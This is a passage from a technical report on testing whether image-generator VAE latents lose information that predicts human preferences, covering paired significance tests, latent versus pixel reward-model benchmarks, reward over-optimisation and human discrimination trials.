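Overconfidence can give the raw-input predictor a higher log-loss than a predictor on the damaged latents. If the raw-input predictor gives every favourite a 90% probability, its accuracy is still 75%, but its log-loss is 0.944 bits, compared with 0.811 bits for a well-calibrated predictor on the damaged latents. Multiplying each predictor's scores by a single factor, chosen on separate validation pairs, removes most of this effect.

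Rescaling doesn't help if the predictor gives the same margin to contested pairs as to pairs where raters agree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models for text produced similar differences in reward on both kinds of example, even after training on every rater's label. A raw-input predictor that does this can't get below 0.811 bits in the example, so the log-loss gap would also be zero. Comparing its predicted probabilities with vote shares on pairs that have many votes would reveal the problem.

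### Losses that disappear in the average

Suppose preferences depend on small print in 5% of the pairs in a test set. The raw-input predictor is right on 80% of these pairs, while the latent predictor is right on 50%, which is chance. If the two are equally accurate on all other pairs, the overall gap is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. A reader would probably call that negligible, even though the latent predictor cannot judge small print. If the latent predictor is 1.6 points better on the other 95% of pairs, perhaps because of better pretraining, the overall gap disappears.

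A paired test is the best way to tell whether a gap of 1.5 points is more than chance. Both predictors are scored on the same pairs, so easy pairs and odd votes affect them equally, and most of that variation cancels. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend pairing for comparisons of language models because it requires no extra data.

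McNemar's test is the standard choice for right-or-wrong results, and it uses only the pairs on which exactly one predictor is right. If the raw-input predictor alone is right on b pairs and the latent predictor alone on c pairs, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows by simulation that the chance of detecting a real difference depends on the size of the test set, the size of the difference and how often the two models are both right or both wrong.

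Miller's sample-size formula makes this concrete. Let δ be the true gap and d the share of pairs on which exactly one predictor is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, the number of pairs is roughly

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ².

In the small-print slice, the latent predictor is guessing, so whether it is right is independent of whether the raw-input predictor is right. Only the raw-input predictor is right on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of pairs, and only the latent predictor is right on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, so d is 50% and δ is 30 points. For the whole test set, d also depends on how often the predictors disagree on the other 95% of pairs, where they make equally many errors.

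| Pairs in the test | True gap | Exactly one predictor right | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no disagreement outside the slice | 1.5 points | 2.5% | about 860 |
| All, with disagreement on 10% of other pairs | 1.5 points | 12% | about 4,200 |
| All, with disagreement on 20% of other pairs | 1.5 points | 21.5% | about 7,500 |
| Only pairs decided by small print | 30 points | 50% | about 36 |

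Two separately trained models will rarely agree on everything outside the slice, so the lower rows for the whole test set are more realistic than the first. An unpaired comparison of accuracies of 75% and 73.5% would need about 13,300 preference pairs for each predictor.

If such pairs make up 5% of a random sample, researchers need to search about 720 pairs to find the 36. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests on patients who have the disease, so the formula in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* divides by the share of such patients. Researchers can avoid the search by creating the pairs deliberately, for example by editing only the ticket conditions.

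With so few pairs, the version of the test matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional and continuity-corrected versions have considerably less power than the plain or mid-p versions. If 14 of the 36 pairs favour the raw-input predictor and 4 favour the latent predictor, the plain statistic is (14 − 4)²/(14 + 4) = 5.6, which is significant.

Collecting more votes per pair can partly make up for having fewer pairs. If 80% of people prefer the legible poster in every slice pair, 15 pairs with four votes each are enough, compared with 36 pairs with one vote each. That takes 60 votes rather than 36, so it is worthwhile only where suitable pairs are scarce.

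These numbers all assume independent pairs. In *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), raters rank several pictures for each prompt, which produces several pairs that share pictures. The usual error bars are then too narrow. Clustered standard errors correct this by treating all pairs from one prompt as a group. In Miller's most extreme example, a reading test with many questions per passage, clustering made the standard error three times larger, which would take nine times as many questions to offset.

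Researchers should also define the slice before they look at the predictions. If they select the pairs on which the raw-input predictor did well, the selection alone creates a gap. If they test 20 slices at the 5% level, on average one will look significant even if the encoder has lost nothing, so they need to use a stricter threshold or confirm the finding on a second set of pairs.

### What must match

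The gap between the two predictors is evidence about the encoder only if they differ in little besides their input. Training data is the easiest thing to match. *DiT-Reward*, for example, describes a latent reward model trained on the same mixture of preference data as the pixel-based HPSv3, so that data differences don't affect the comparison.

Pretraining is harder to control for. In that comparison, the latent model's backbone came from an image generator and HPSv3's came from a vision-language model. When the developers used each model to train a generator, HPSv3 tended to push up saturation and contrast, while the latent model could lead to muted colours and weaker agreement with the prompt. *DiT-Reward* attributes these differences to pretraining and architecture. Two models trained on the same choices can therefore rank pictures differently for reasons unrelated to what the VAE kept.

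A weak raw-input predictor makes the encoder look better than it is. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reward models others have built on CLIP, an older network trained on pictures and their captions, are limited by CLIP's capacity. If such a model is the only baseline, a latent predictor can match it even though the encoder has lost details that a stronger pixel-based model would use.

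Image resolution can make the gap between the two predictors too small or too large. If the raw-input predictor shrinks each poster to 224 pixels, it loses the small print too, so the gap is zero even though the latents have lost the print. If the latents come from shrunken pictures but the other predictor receives the originals, the gap includes the effect of shrinking as well as that of the encoder. Liu and colleagues resized each training picture to the nearest of several standard sizes, so over 80% kept their original resolution. For a matched comparison, the pixel-based predictor would need the same sizes.

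Either both predictors should also have the prompt or neither should. People often prefer the picture that fits the prompt better, and a predictor without the prompt can't account for that. If only the raw-input predictor receives it, this difference will add to the gap between the predictors, even if the latents are perfect.

One closely matched design is to train the same transformer from scratch, once on latents and once on pixels, changing only the first layer. For a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels, patches of 16 × 16 pixels give 4,096 positions. If the latents are downsampled by a factor of 8, blocks of 2 × 2 latent cells give the same 4,096 positions, each covering the same part of the picture. If the latents have 16 channels, the first layer receives 64 numbers per position from the latents and 768 from the pixels. This design is a natural application of known methods, but it isn't taken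 from a published study.

Even then, the network may need more preference data to learn useful features from pixels than from latents. Repeating the comparison with larger training sets shows whether the gap is still changing. The comparison also needs several training runs with different random starting weights, because McNemar's test treats the two trained predictors as fixed and doesn't measure variation between training runs.

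### Scoring originals and reconstructions with the same model

Keeping the predictor fixed avoids most of the matching problems. Researchers score both original images in each pair with an existing pixel-based reward model, encode and decode the images, and score the reconstructions with the same model. They then count the pairs whose ranking has changed. The test needs no training or human labels, so it can cover far more pairs than a study with raters. The count is a proxy for the actual choice-reversal rate, which researchers measure by asking people to choose between reconstructions.

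Reconstruction can change the reward model's ranking of a pair for better or worse. Suppose the ranking changes in 80 of 1,000 pairs. If the ranking matched the recorded human choice in 60 of these before reconstruction and in the other 20 after it, the model's accuracy has fallen by 4 points, and McNemar's statistic is 40²/80 = 20. If the split is 40 and 40, accuracy hasn't changed. Where human choices exist, it makes sense to report both how many pairs matched only before reconstruction and how many matched only after it.

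Many ranking changes will also come from near-ties. If the model's scores for two originals differ by 0.1, it gives the higher-scoring one only a 52.5% chance of being preferred, and almost any disturbance can reverse the order. It helps to report changes by the size of the original margin and to include a control that recompresses the originals slightly or shifts them by one pixel. This shows how many rankings change without any visible damage. If the control changes 5% of rankings and reconstruction changes 6%, there is little evidence of a loss.

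The greatest weakness of this test is that the reward model may be insensitive to the detail the encoder destroyed. A model that shrinks its input or never learned to reward legible print will rank the posters by other features, so the ranking will be the same before and after reconstruction. Passing the test therefore means little unless the model also scores the legible version higher when given two versions of an original poster, edited so that only the small print differs.

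Decoder artefacts that people would ignore may also change the reward model's scores. For example, a decoder might slightly increase a picture's saturation, which would raise its score if the model scores saturated colours more highly. If the effect is stronger on one picture in a pair, their ranking can flip even though the latents preserved everything that matters to people. Retraining the reward model on reconstructions, with the original human choices as labels, would let it learn to ignore consistent artefacts. The test would then require training, but it could still use the same pretrained network for both inputs.

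Test pictures made by a generator that uses the same VAE have already come out of its decoder once, so encoding and decoding them again will probably change them less than it would change photographs or pictures from other generators. Testing on these pictures can therefore make the encoder seem to lose less information than it would on the wider range of pictures in most preference datasets.

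## What reward models that read latents have shown

Several groups have trained reward models on latents and compared them with HPSv3, which reads pixels. The best latent models now match it on standard benchmarks. These comparisons are the closest published results to a measurement of the gap between latents and pixels in predicting preferences, although the developers were trying to build better, more efficient reward models, not test encoders.

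### From a latent to a score

In the usual design, a frozen VAE encoder turns the finished picture into a latent, and a diffusion backbone processes the latent together with the prompt. The backbone comes from an image generator that learned from noisy latents, so developers usually add some noise first. In most recent models the noisy latent is

z_t = (1 − t) · z_0 + t · ε,

where z_0 is the clean latent, ε is random Gaussian noise, and t is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise).

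The developers take the vectors that the backbone's intermediate layers compute for each position in the picture and pool them into a single vector. A small network, the scoring head, turns this vector into the score r. They don't use the backbone's final output, which is a prediction of how to remove the noise. Training on recorded choices adjusts the head and usually the backbone, but never the VAE.

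*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* introduces LRM, which uses the backbone of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL and averages the vectors over all positions. Liu and colleagues built DiNa-LRM mainly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a head that learns which positions to weight. *DiT-Reward* uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and a plain average.

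A reward model can read latents without a diffusion backbone. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) applies a small six-layer transformer directly to the final latent. For video generation, *DOLLAR* (2024) trained small latent-reading models to reproduce the scores of two pixel-based reward models.

The main advantage of reward models that read latents is speed. *DiT-Reward* reports that, for 512 × 512 pictures, scoring a generator's own latent took 54 milliseconds, compared with 89 for HPSv3. When the latent model had to encode a finished picture first, it took 154 milliseconds. The benchmark accuracies below all come from this slower route, because the benchmarks consist of finished pictures. They are relevant here because encoding is the step at which information can be lost.

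### Results on image benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested latent and pixel-based models on four benchmarks of picture pairs, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. One benchmark, ImageReward, has the same name as a reward model.

| Model | Input | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRM, SDXL backbone | Latents | 60.4% | 71.2% | 53.8% | 61.6% | 61.7% |
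| DiNa-LRM, SDXL backbone | Latents | 60.9% | 81.0% | 74.9% | 69.4% | 71.6% |
| DiNa-LRM, SD 3.5 Medium backbone | Latents | 60.3% | 82.1% | 75.0% | 68.4% | 71.5% |
| The same, combining three noise levels | Latents | 61.8% | 84.3% | 74.9% | 69.0% | 72.5% |
| HPSv3 | Pixels | 67.0% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 74.8% |

HPSv3 leads the best of these latent models by 2.4 points on average. The lead is about 1 point on HPDv2 and HPDv3, 2 points on GenAI-Bench and more than 5 points on ImageReward.

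The training data differed too much for these gaps to measure what the encoder lost. Liu and colleagues trained DiNa-LRM on about 0.8 million comparisons from the HPDv3 dataset. HPSv3 was trained on 1.17 million, according to *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026). The mix of sources may also have differed. The public HPSv3 recipe adds samples from several older datasets, including ImageReward's training data. If DiNa-LRM's subset contained fewer of those pairs, that would help explain why it did worst on the ImageReward benchmark.

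LRM's training data differed even more from HPSv3's. Its developers used 168,539 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, about a third of the pairs that had a winner. They kept a pair only if the winner scored at least as high as the loser on two automatic measures of how well a picture fits its prompt, and not much lower on an aesthetic measure. The filter would probably have removed a pair in which people chose a poster for its legible small print even though it fitted the prompt slightly less well. Scoring finished pictures was also not LRM's main task.

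*DiT-Reward* trains on HPSv3's mixture, which removes most of the difference in data. It reports results on ImageReward, HPDv2, HPDv3 and PickScore's benchmark, which replaces GenAI-Bench.

| Model | Training of the backbone | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, 2.5 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 57.9% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| SD 3.5 Large, 8.1 billion parameters | Frozen | 57.5% | 60.9% | 78.0% | 72.3% |
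| SD 3.5 Large (the main DiT-Reward model) | Fine-tuned | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |
| HPSv3 (pixels) | Fine-tuned | 66.8% | 65.1% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

DiT-Reward's main model beats HPSv3 on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The largest lead is on PickScore, where the DiT-Reward team ran HPSv3 themselves. These leads are too small to show that latents are better than pixels, and it is safer to treat the two models as tied. On HPDv3, DiT-Reward leads by 0.7 points, but HPSv3's own score differs by 0.9 points between this comparison (76.9%) and that of Liu and colleagues (76.0%).

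### Scores from very noisy latents

The accuracies above come from clean or moderately noisy latents. Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, tested latents at a noise level of 0.8, where the noise has four times the weight of the picture. They kept the backbone frozen and added 32 learned vectors, called registers. The registers collect information from the picture and the prompt at successive layers without changing what the generator computes.

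With a Stable Diffusion 3 Medium backbone, the registers averaged 68.3% on the four benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, compared with 66.5% for DiNa-LRM at the same noise level. With a FLUX.1-dev backbone, the registers averaged 70.0%. HPSv3 averaged 74.8%, but this is only a reference point because it was given clean pictures, which are far better input.

Feng and colleagues trained the registers to reproduce the rankings of two pixel-based reward models, HPSv3 and ImageReward, and used human choices only for testing. This limits what we can learn about an encoder from their results. If small print doesn't affect HPSv3's rankings, training a latent model on those rankings gives it no signal about small print, whether or not the latents contain it. The same limitation applies to the latent models in *DOLLAR*.

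### Video

A video latent compresses time as well as space. Wan, a widely used video generator, compresses a clip of 81 frames at 480 × 832 pixels into a latent of about 2.1 million numbers, roughly 46 times fewer than the clip's pixel values. Each time step in the latent covers about four frames, so the encoder could lose a brief flicker even if it keeps every object.

In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such latents contain information about motion quality. They generated videos from portrait footage with Wan 2.1, and professional annotators labelled the motion as qualified, partially qualified or unqualified. The researchers removed the partially qualified videos, which left about 24,000 with a yes-or-no label. These labels describe single videos, so the accuracies aren't comparable with those for pairs of pictures.

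Probes on the frozen backbone reached 78.8% accuracy at every layer tested, from the 8th to the 40th. This equals the accuracy of VideoAlign, a reward model that takes decoded video. Fine-tuning the backbone across many noise levels raised accuracy to 85.5%, with the best result at a noise level of 0.8.

Mi and colleagues interpret the equal accuracy at every layer, 78.8%, as evidence that information about motion is spread throughout the network. But if 78.8% of the test videos had the same label, a probe that always gave that label would also score 78.8% at every layer. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing the share of the more common label.

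The fine-tuned model's lead over VideoAlign doesn't show that the latents contain more information than the pixels. The fine-tuned model learned from labels from the same collection of portrait videos as the test, while VideoAlign learned from other preference data. The videos also came from a Wan generator, so encoding them again with its VAE probably lost little. Excluding the partially qualified videos removed the cases where subtle details were most likely to matter.

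Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LatSearch*, trained another latent reward model for video to score visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. Each training target is the decoded video's score multiplied by how similar the noisy latent is to the final clean one. This is useful for abandoning bad videos early, but the resulting scores partly reflect how noisy the latent is, so they are hard to use as a measure of what the encoder kept.

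### Different accuracies from the same latents

For images, we can estimate how much accuracy depends on the predictor by comparing models that use the same encoder. In the DiT-Reward experiments, replacing the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium backbone with the Large one raised accuracy by 5.8 to 9.1 points, and fine-tuning the Large backbone instead of freezing it added 5.3 to 9.5 points. Both backbones share a latent space, so none of these gains came from a better latent.

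The Medium version is 5.4 points behind HPSv3 on HPDv3 and 8.9 points behind on ImageReward, with the same mixture of training data. The Large model's results show that most or all of this gap has a cause other than the VAE losing preference-relevant information. If the developers had published only the Medium version, many readers would have concluded that the VAE had lost that information.

The gap between LRM and DiNa-LRM is even larger. With SDXL backbones, LRM scored 53.8% on HPDv3, hardly better than guessing, while DiNa-LRM scored 74.9%. Training data probably explains much of this gap, since DiNa-LRM had trained on pairs from HPDv3 and LRM hadn't. A reward model can therefore score close to chance even when the latents contain most of what HPSv3 could use.

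*DiT-Reward* also tested probes on single layers of one frozen backbone. Their accuracy on HPDv3 rose from 58.7% at layer 0 to 72.0% at layer 24, then declined in the final layers. By the data processing inequality, layer 24 cannot contain more information about the picture than the latent from which the backbone computed it. The 13-point rise therefore reflects how much easier the information became to use and, to some extent, the influence of the prompt.

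Larger backbones don't always help. In tests by Liu and colleagues, DiNa-LRM averaged 70.2% accuracy with Z-Image-Turbo (about 7 billion parameters) and 69.9% with FLUX.1-dev (about 12 billion), slightly below its 71.5% with the 2-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They suspect that larger generators spread the useful features over more layers, and they lacked the computing power to search for the best layers. Their results on Medium support this explanation, because using 20 layers instead of 12 raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 72.8%, while using only 8 lowered it to 68.1%.

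These results make it difficult to compare encoders by comparing the reward models built on them. We also can't train one reward model and apply it to the latents of two encoders. When the version of LRM built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was used to train Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same VAE, a measure of how accurately pictures follow their prompts rose from 48.6 to 56.0. When it was used to train SDXL, which has a different VAE, the measure fell from 49.4 to 40.9. The reward model had learned to read the latents of a different VAE, so the fall doesn't show that SDXL's latents are poorer.

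### Why adding noise can improve accuracy

DiNa-LRM was most accurate at noise levels between about 0.3 and 0.7 and less accurate on nearly clean latents. Adding random noise can only remove information about the picture, so the improvement must come from the predictor, probably because pretraining prepared its backbone for noisy latents. Liu and colleagues suggest that intermediate noise better balances the picture's content and the features that separate good pictures from bad ones.

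Noise during training made an even larger difference. A version trained only on clean latents scored 74.4% on HPDv3 but 59.2% on HPDv2, while training at a fixed noise level of 0.7 gave 73.3% and 73.8%. The clean-latent version predicted choices well on pairs like those in its training set, but much of what it learned didn't transfer to older pictures. Someone who tested it only on HPDv2 would have found it 26 points behind HPSv3 and might have attributed the gap to the encoder rather than to the training.

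Because the noise is random, a pair's ranking can change between runs. Liu and colleagues scored 1,000 HPDv3 pairs ten times each. On average, 2.3% of a pair's runs disagreed with the majority at a noise level of 0.4, and 6.3% did at 0.8. For most pairs, the ranking therefore depends on features that survive a good deal of noise. These probably include overall composition, colour and style. They are less likely to include small print, which covers only a few latent cells and so leaves little to average the noise over.

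At a noise level of 0.8, the FLUX.1-dev registers trained on HPSv3's rankings still scored 73.3% on HPDv3, less than 3 points below HPSv3 on clean pictures. If the latents are scaled to the same variance as the noise, the noise at this level has 16 times the power of the picture. A benchmark on which this much noise lowers the score so little is unlikely to detect the loss of small details.

Feng and colleagues added identical noise to both pictures of a pair during training. If they did the same in testing, some of the noise's effect may have cancelled when the two scores were compared, so more detail may have remained usable than the power ratio suggests. Testing the registers on edited pairs that differ only in small print would show whether such detail remained usable.

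### The influence of pooling and the prompt

Averaging over positions is a weak way to detect a small defect, as the earlier calculation for a garbled word showed. But each transformer layer can move information between positions, so a deep layer can in principle spread a signal of faulty text across the whole picture, where it survives the average. Layer 0 has had almost no chance to do this. Some of the rise from 58.7% to 72.0% in DiT-Reward's probes may therefore occur because averaging puts early layers at a disadvantage, and a spatial probe at layer 0 might do considerably better.

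Results differ on how much pooling matters. In DiNa-LRM, replacing the learned weighting with a plain average lowered mean accuracy from 71.5% to 71.0%. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, removing the registers lowered mean accuracy from 68.3% to 64.3%. The effect may have been smaller in DiNa-LRM because training also adjusted its backbone, which could adapt to the averaging, while a frozen backbone could not. Neither result shows how pooling affects small details, because the benchmarks may contain few pairs in which the preference depends on them.

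The prompt also affects the probes' accuracy. DiT-Reward computes its scores from the picture's vectors alone, but every layer of the backbone mixes information from the prompt into them. At layer 0, the vectors contain little of this information, so a probe can hardly judge whether the picture shows what the user asked for, whereas a probe at layer 24 can. The rise in accuracy therefore combines better use of the picture with access to the prompt, and the published probes can't separate these effects. Training the same probes with an empty prompt, or giving every probe a separate encoding of the prompt, would help separate them.

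Other results confirm that the prompt matters. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found that including text features and using several layers were both critical for performance, while most other choices about the head mattered less. LRM computes its features with and without the prompt and enlarges the difference. This made its scores agree more with a measure of prompt fit and less with a measure of aesthetics, even though the latents were the same.

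A latent model's weakness on prompt fit is poor evidence of encoder loss, because the difference between two dogs and three, or between a red car and a blue one, is usually large enough for any of these VAEs to preserve. HPSv3's advantage more plausibly comes from the pretraining of its vision-language backbone.

### What near-parity supports

DiT-Reward received pictures only as 16-channel VAE latents, yet it predicted human choices as well as HPSv3, a strong pixel-based model trained on the same mixture of data. The latents must therefore have kept most of the information that HPSv3 uses to predict the labels in these benchmarks, or other information that predicts them equally well.

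But the conclusion applies only to typical pairs. If small print determines the preference in 5% of pairs, losing it entirely might lower accuracy by 1.5 points, as in the earlier example. Changes to the backbone and its training moved accuracy by 5 to 10 points, so they could easily hide such a loss.

The comparison between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium suggests that the benchmarks would miss a much broader loss too. For a picture of the same size, SDXL's latent has a quarter as many numbers as Stable Diffusion 3.5's, but DiNa-LRM averaged 71.6% with SDXL and 71.5% with Medium. The more natural explanation is that the extra numbers mostly describe details that rarely decide these pairs, or that the reward model doesn't use, though SDXL's backbone may have made up for a poorer latent.

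Older preference data are particularly unsuitable for testing small text. Pick-a-Pic consists mainly of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, whose small text is usually garbled. When the text is illegible in both pictures of a pair, people can't choose between them by legibility, so the pair can't be used to test whether a latent preserves differences in legibility. HPDv3 is more useful because it includes pictures from newer generators, but overall accuracy on it doesn't show how many of its pairs depend on text.

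DiT-Reward and HPSv3 are nearly equal in accuracy, but each gets more than 22% of the choices in HPDv3 wrong. Disagreement between people explains some of these errors. Details lost from the latent could explain others, and DiT-Reward could still match HPSv3 if HPSv3 gets the same choices wrong.

Comparison with a better pixel-based model could reveal such a loss. *HPSv3++* (2026), built on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, reports 79.1% accuracy on aesthetic choices and 88.1% on choices about following the prompt. These figures come from its own test set, so they can't be compared with DiT-Reward's 77.6%. Running both models on the same pairs would be an easy next step.

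### "Latent-invisible artifacts" and over-optimisation

Liu and colleagues warn that latent reward models may underweight some pixel-level flaws, and that training a generator on the models' scores could amplify these flaws. They propose adding a light check on the decoded pixels to penalise what they call "latent-invisible artifacts". They present the problem as a limitation of the approach and don't measure how often such flaws occur.

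Calling a flaw "invisible" can be misleading. A generator's own latent normally determines the decoded picture, so if the flaw is visible there, "invisible" means only that the reward model doesn't respond to it. The encoder may have removed similar flaws from the training pictures, so the model never learned to penalise them. Those flaws may also have survived encoding but been too rare in the training data, or the added noise may have hidden them.

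Liu and colleagues and the DiT-Reward team also observed over-optimisation, in which a generator's reward keeps rising while its pictures stop improving or get worse. With DiNa-LRM, long training led the generator to add people nobody had asked for and to drift towards an anime style. With DiT-Reward, faces and objects became rigid and front-facing, and invented details accumulated.

This problem came from what the model had learned to reward, and it doesn't prove that the encoder lost information. A latent can easily represent something as large as an unwanted person, and Liu and colleagues found that their model tended to give pictures with people higher scores. In the DiT-Reward experiments, over-optimisation also became visible at a similar stage, around step 1,020, whether the reward came from the latent model or from HPSv3. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* likewise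 reports that generators can exploit HPSv3 with attractive pictures that don't follow the prompt.

Before over-optimisation set in, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated pictures from the generator trained with DiT-Reward 0.49 and 0.68 points higher for detail, on a ten-point scale, than those from the generator trained with HPSv3, across the matched checkpoints. However, the judges scored whether relevant details were present and well rendered, and had no original to compare them with. The training pictures were also only 512 pixels wide, too small for much fine print. The generator could therefore have earned higher marks for detail even if DiT-Reward cannot tell legible ticket conditions from meaningless strokes.

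## Asking raters to tell originals from reconstructions

DiT-Reward and HPSv3 could reach the same accuracy on a benchmark even if both ignored small print. Human raters can test an encoder without a reward model. Researchers encode and decode each original, then check whether raters can tell the reconstruction from the original. If raters can tell the two apart, either the latent has lost a visible detail or the decoder has failed to render it. If they can't, the conclusion depends on what they were shown and what they were asked to decide.

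### Four kinds of trial

The simplest trial is a two-alternative forced choice. The rater sees a poster and its reconstruction side by side, in random order, and has to pick the original. Raters who see no difference must guess, so they are right half the time. A "not sure" option would make cautious raters seem to see less than confident ones.

In an ABX trial, A is the original, B is the reconstruction, and X is a copy of one of them. The rater decides whether X matches A or B, and doesn't need to know what an original should look like. For example, if the reconstruction has a slightly warmer tint, it may look just as authentic as the original, but a rater who notices the tint can still match X correctly.

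In a same-different trial, the rater sees two pictures and decides whether they are identical. Some pairs contain the original twice, and others contain the original and its reconstruction. Without the identical pairs, a rater who always answered "different" would get a perfect score.

Raters notice more differences when the two pictures alternate in the same place on the screen. Side by side, they have to move their eyes and remember what they saw, but when the pictures alternate, a letter that differs between them seems to jump. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) describes the flicker test in AIC-2, a JPEG committee standard for checking whether compression is visually lossless. The compressed image alternates rapidly with the original, and raters choose the picture that doesn't flicker. In the paper's own, slower method, raters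 hold down a button to switch between the two images, at most twice a second, and then rate the damage from 0 to 100. The speed limit stops them from creating flicker, which would make differences more visible than in normal viewing.

A test's name does not reliably show what raters did. *VoCodec* (2026) reports "ABX" results for speech, but its listeners chose which of two codecs sounded better or said they had no preference. *Region-Adaptive Generative Compression with Spatially Varying Diffusion Models* (2026) describes its study as a two-alternative forced choice, but participants saw the original above two reconstructions and chose the reconstruction they preferred. Neither test measures whether people can tell a reconstruction from its original.

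### Sensitivity

The percentage of correct answers depends on both the kind of trial and how visible the difference is. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each picture gives the rater an impression, such as how crisp the print looks, and that this impression varies between viewings, following a bell curve. Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the average impressions of the original and the reconstruction, measured in standard deviations.

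In a two-alternative trial, the rater picks the picture that gives the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, so

proportion correct = Φ(d'/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A d' of 1 therefore means about 76% correct.

The other trials give lower percentages at the same sensitivity. The table assumes that raters judge only how far apart the impressions are and that they set the best possible threshold for answering "different".

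| d' | Two-alternative | ABX | Same-different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 52% | 51% |
| 1 | 76% | 58% | 56% |
| 2 | 92% | 75% | 68% |

An ABX score of 58% may look like a near pass, but it corresponds to the same sensitivity as 76% in a two-alternative test.

Image researchers often measure visibility in just-noticeable differences (JNDs) instead. One JND is commonly defined as the lowest level of distortion that observers have a 50% chance of perceiving (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2026, *JPEG AIC2026*). If observers guess when they miss the distortion, they get 75% of two-alternative trials right at one JND, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.95.

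### How many trials a test needs

Suppose raters are right with probability p, and we want an 80% chance of detecting that they do better than guessing, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. With the normal approximation, the number of independent trials is

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

For p = 55%, this gives about 616 trials. A study with 100 trials would detect the same ability only about a quarter of the time. For a much larger effect, d' = 1, about 21 two-alternative trials are enough, compared with about 225 ABX trials or 495 same-different trials. Two-alternative trials are therefore much more efficient when raters know how originals differ from reconstructions.

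Suppose raters are right on 55 of 100 trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so the result is compatible with both guessing and a modest ability to see the difference.

Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score (MOS) and Just Noticeable Difference (JND)?*, show how often a significance test can miss a real difference. They took a compressed version of each source video from an earlier experiment, at the compression level where a quarter of viewers could see a difference from the original. Twenty participants then rated the damage with the original available. The ratings differed significantly from the original's for only 10.71% of the source videos. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the small quality difference and the limited number of participants.

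To claim that a reconstruction is practically indistinguishable from its original, researchers need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they set a margin within which they would treat performance as practically the same as guessing, for example 45% to 55% correct. The lower limit matters because raters who consistently mistake a sharpened reconstruction for the original will score below 50%, even though they see a difference. Researchers can claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the percentage correct lies entirely inside the margin. If raters really are guessing, a test with this margin needs about 850 independent trials for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

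The same problem affects comparisons between codecs. *LILAC* (Yi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new speech codec scored 2.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than the competitor closest to it in bitrate, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.3 to 9.0. The difference isn't significant, but the interval includes an advantage of 9 points, so the codecs may not be equally good. The result wouldn't support a claim that they differ by no more than 5 points, for example.

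An equivalence test uses an average, so it can hide serious damage, just as an overall preference-prediction gap can. If raters always spot the reconstruction for one picture in ten and guess on the rest, they are right 55% of the time. An encoder that ruins only posters with small print could therefore come close to passing on a varied set of pictures, so such posters need a separate test.

### Trials that share raters or images

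The numbers above hold only if trials are independent, but most studies show the same pictures to several raters and have each rater judge many pictures. Answers from the same rater are correlated because some raters have sharper eyes than others, and answers about the same picture are correlated because some reconstructions have more obvious flaws.

If each rater completes m trials and the correlation between a rater's answers is ρ, a correction from survey statistics multiplies the required number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 trials per rater and a correlation of only 0.05, the 616 trials become about 1,200. Showing the same images to several raters increases the number further.

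In *FaceNet versus VGG Features in Wasserstein Distortion for Face Image Compression*, Wang and Ballé (2026) compressed 20 photographs of faces with two versions of a codec. One was designed to preserve features from a general image-recognition network, and the other to preserve features from a face-recognition network. Eight participants each compared all 20 pairs of reconstructions, giving 160 judgements. For each pair, they chose the reconstruction more similar to the original, which was on display, and they could switch between the two reconstructions in place.

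Participants chose the version based on face recognition in 116 of the 160 judgements, or 72.5%. If these judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 66% to 79%. Wang and Ballé instead repeatedly resampled both participants and images from their data, which gave an interval of 56.9% to 87.5%, more than twice as wide. The 160 judgements were therefore about as informative as 33 independent ones.

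Two of the eight participants wrote the paper, and the others were members of their research group or acquaintances of the first author. Without the two authors' votes, the figure was 84 of 120, or 70%, so those votes didn't determine the direction of the result. Participants weren't told which version was which, but people who work on a codec may still recognise its typical flaws. Wang and Ballé call the evidence preliminary.

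### What raters are able to see

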